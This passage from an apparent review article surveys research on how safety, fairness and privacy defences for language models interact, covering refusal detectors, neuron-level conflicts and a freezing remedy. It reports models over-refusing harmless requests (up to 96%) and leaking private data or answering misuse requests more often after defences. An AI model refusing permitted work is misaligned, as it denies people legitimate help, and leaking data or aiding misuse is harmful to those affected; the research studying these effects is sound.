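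Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, also found that results depended on the test. They compared ordinary language models with versions trained to reason step by step, which is meant to improve performance, not to serve as a defence. When the prompt included examples of refusing to share personal data, training on written-out reasoning raised the leak rate from 22% to 83%. When the examples encouraged disclosure, the same training lowered the rate from 97% to 88%. The reasoning models had evidently lost most of the original models' ability to follow examples of refusal.

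### Refusals and low scores

Whether a model refuses biased questions is a weak measure of fairness because it doesn't compare how the model treats different groups of people, as group fairness does. A model could refuse every question about stereotypes and still write weaker reference letters for women. It could also answer such a question by explaining why the stereotype is false, which would be a good response but would count as a risk under this test.

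Bias agreement is closer than bias recognition to what most people mean by bias, although it measures what a model endorses when asked and not how it treats its users. Bias recognition is more like a knowledge test, since a model can recognize a stereotype without avoiding it.

Refusals affect more than the fairness results, because four of the nine scores depend on the same automatic refusal detector. A general shift in willingness to answer would change several of them together. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) found in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment* that when refusals weakened in one area, refusals of biased questions could weaken too. An apparent interaction between safety and fairness may therefore partly reflect a model's general tendency to refuse, which affects both tests.

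The refusal detector may be unreliable for some models. According to the published scores, the original Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters refused 31% of harmful requests but 80% of harmless ones. After a fairness edit, it refused about 9% of harmful requests and 96% of harmless ones. Refusal training would not explain this pattern. The model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the detector may have mistaken aimless text for refusals.

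Percentages can also make tiny changes look dramatic. On Gemma, the NPO defence raised the score for biased questions fourfold, from 0.21% to 0.84%, but those scores match an increase from one unrefused question out of 475 to four. The researchers sensibly excluded this comparison from their totals.

They still use a similar case to show how much defences differ, contrasting a 33.5% fall in unrefused direct requests on Gemma under DPO with a rise of more than 200% under Safe Unlearning. The fall, from 2.4% to 1.6%, is small enough for their own rule to exclude it, while the rise, from 2.4% to 31%, would matter to anyone using the model. Reporting both scores, as the paper's appendix does, avoids this confusion.

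### Testing whether the defence is responsible

Any further training can change a language model, so the researchers compared four of the increases with ordinary training on school mathematics problems. They matched the number of steps, batch size, learning rate and general method of updating the parameters.

| Model and defence | Risk | Change with defence | Change with mathematics training |
|---|---|---|---|
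| Llama, 1 billion, NPO | Misuse | +35.2% | −5.8% |
| Llama, 1 billion, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +35.7% | +10.1% |
| Llama, 8 billion, Unbias | Privacy judgement | +19.6% | −12.5% |
| Gemma, 2 billion, task vector | Misuse | +56.3% | +19.9% |

The amount of training alone doesn't explain these increases. But the researchers chose four cases with large effects. Mathematics problems also differ from the defences' training data in subject as well as purpose, so a better control for Unbias would use text about the same social groups without trying to remove stereotypes. The mathematics training noticeably raised two of the risks too, so training of any kind may cause part of those side effects.

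The researchers then looked for a cause inside the models. They ranked neurons, the individual units in the network, by their influence on a word that signals a risk, such as "Yes" for approving of a privacy violation. For each pair of risks, they kept the neurons that ranked highly for both and tested the effect of raising or lowering each one's activation. In seven selected cases, they found between 30 and 185 neurons for which changing the activation increased one risk and reduced the other.

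In the five cases where the defence had raised a risk, resetting these neurons to their activations in the original model reversed 22% to 95% of the increase in the telltale word's probability. Resetting other, similar neurons from the same layers reversed less than 4%, which is good evidence that the selected neurons contribute to the effect. However, the test covers only the first word of the model's answer, and the rest may not follow from it.

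The number of such neurons alone can't predict whether a defence will raise the other risk. In the case with the most, 185, DPO lowered bias agreement by 61%. The neurons may still help explain a side effect after someone has measured it.

Finally, the researchers repeated the training with the parameters of these neurons fixed, which they call Conflict-Aware Freezing. On the smaller Llama model, NPO had raised misuse from 37% to 50%. With 83 neurons frozen, misuse rose only to 42%, and the privacy defence still met its target. Across five cases, freezing removed between 35% and 196% of the increase in risk. A figure above 100% means that the risk ended up below its original level.

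It is too early to rely on this remedy. The researchers didn't report what happens when they freeze the same number of randomly chosen neurons, or whether freezing raises other risks. A developer also has to know which risk the defence will affect before choosing the neurons, so the method can't protect against a side effect that nobody has looked for.

### Where other studies agree

Other studies find that training a language model for one purpose changes other risks, but the direction differs between studies. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) reports that preference training on general-purpose conversations raised agreement with stereotypes by 150% and privacy leakage by 12%, on average, in four models with up to 7 billion parameters. In CrossRiskEval, DPO lowered agreement with stereotypes in all three models, by 20% to 61%.

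The difference may come from the training data. Li and colleagues used conversations meant to make models helpful and harmless, and suspect that these taught the models to agree with whatever a user says. CrossRiskEval used DPO specifically to discourage unsafe responses, which could make a model more likely to disagree. The studies also started from different models, so neither is enough to conclude that preference training increases bias in general.

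In *The Tug of War Within*, Qian, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied whether models respond appropriately to questions that involve bias or private information. Fine-tuning all the parameters lowered the fairness score in four model families. The privacy score rose in three of them and fell in the fourth. Qwen2's fairness score, for example, dropped from 67% to 54% while its privacy score rose from 74% to 79%.

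Qian and colleagues also target parts of the network shared by two risks, but they set the relevant weights to zero without further training. This raised Qwen2's scores to 75% for fairness and 84% for privacy. Their study and CrossRiskEval both support the idea that shared components link the two risks. They give less support to the idea that the trade-off is fixed, since removing some of those components improved both scores.

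Meng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses at Odds*, a follow-up by several of the CrossRiskEval researchers, tested what happens when a developer adds a second defence to a model that already has one. They measured how much of the first defence's benefit the second one undid. With *S*₀, *S*₁ and *S*₂ for the first defence's target risk before any defence, after the first and after both, the measure is

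$$\text{RRR}=\frac{S_2-S_1}{S_0-S_1}$$

On a small Llama model, DPO cut the rate of harmful responses from about 65% to 47%. Adding NPO as a second defence raised it to 51%, undoing 23% of the reduction. When a different safety defence came first, adding NPO lowered the rate further.

Meng and colleagues counted 57 conflicts among 144 ordered pairs of defences across six models. A pair counted as a conflict if the second defence worked but weakened the first, however slightly. In 31 of the 57, the second defence undid at least a tenth of the first one's benefit.

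The most consistent conflict involved adversarial training, here a safety defence that alters the model's internal representation of a prompt. When it followed either of two fairness defences, it undid 19% to 72% of their benefit on every model. Conflicts also varied with order, occurring in 30 of 48 pairs that began with a fairness defence, 18 that began with safety and nine that began with privacy. Starting with the privacy defence looks like a sensible order to test first, but each result comes from a single training run.

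The largest models tested in CrossRiskEval and its follow-up have 13 billion and 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading commercial models. Repeating these experiments on a commercial model would require access to it before and after each defence, which companies rarely give outsiders. Kini and colleagues reviewed OpenAI's own technical reports for o1, GPT-4 and GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6, and found tests of safety and bias but none of privacy.
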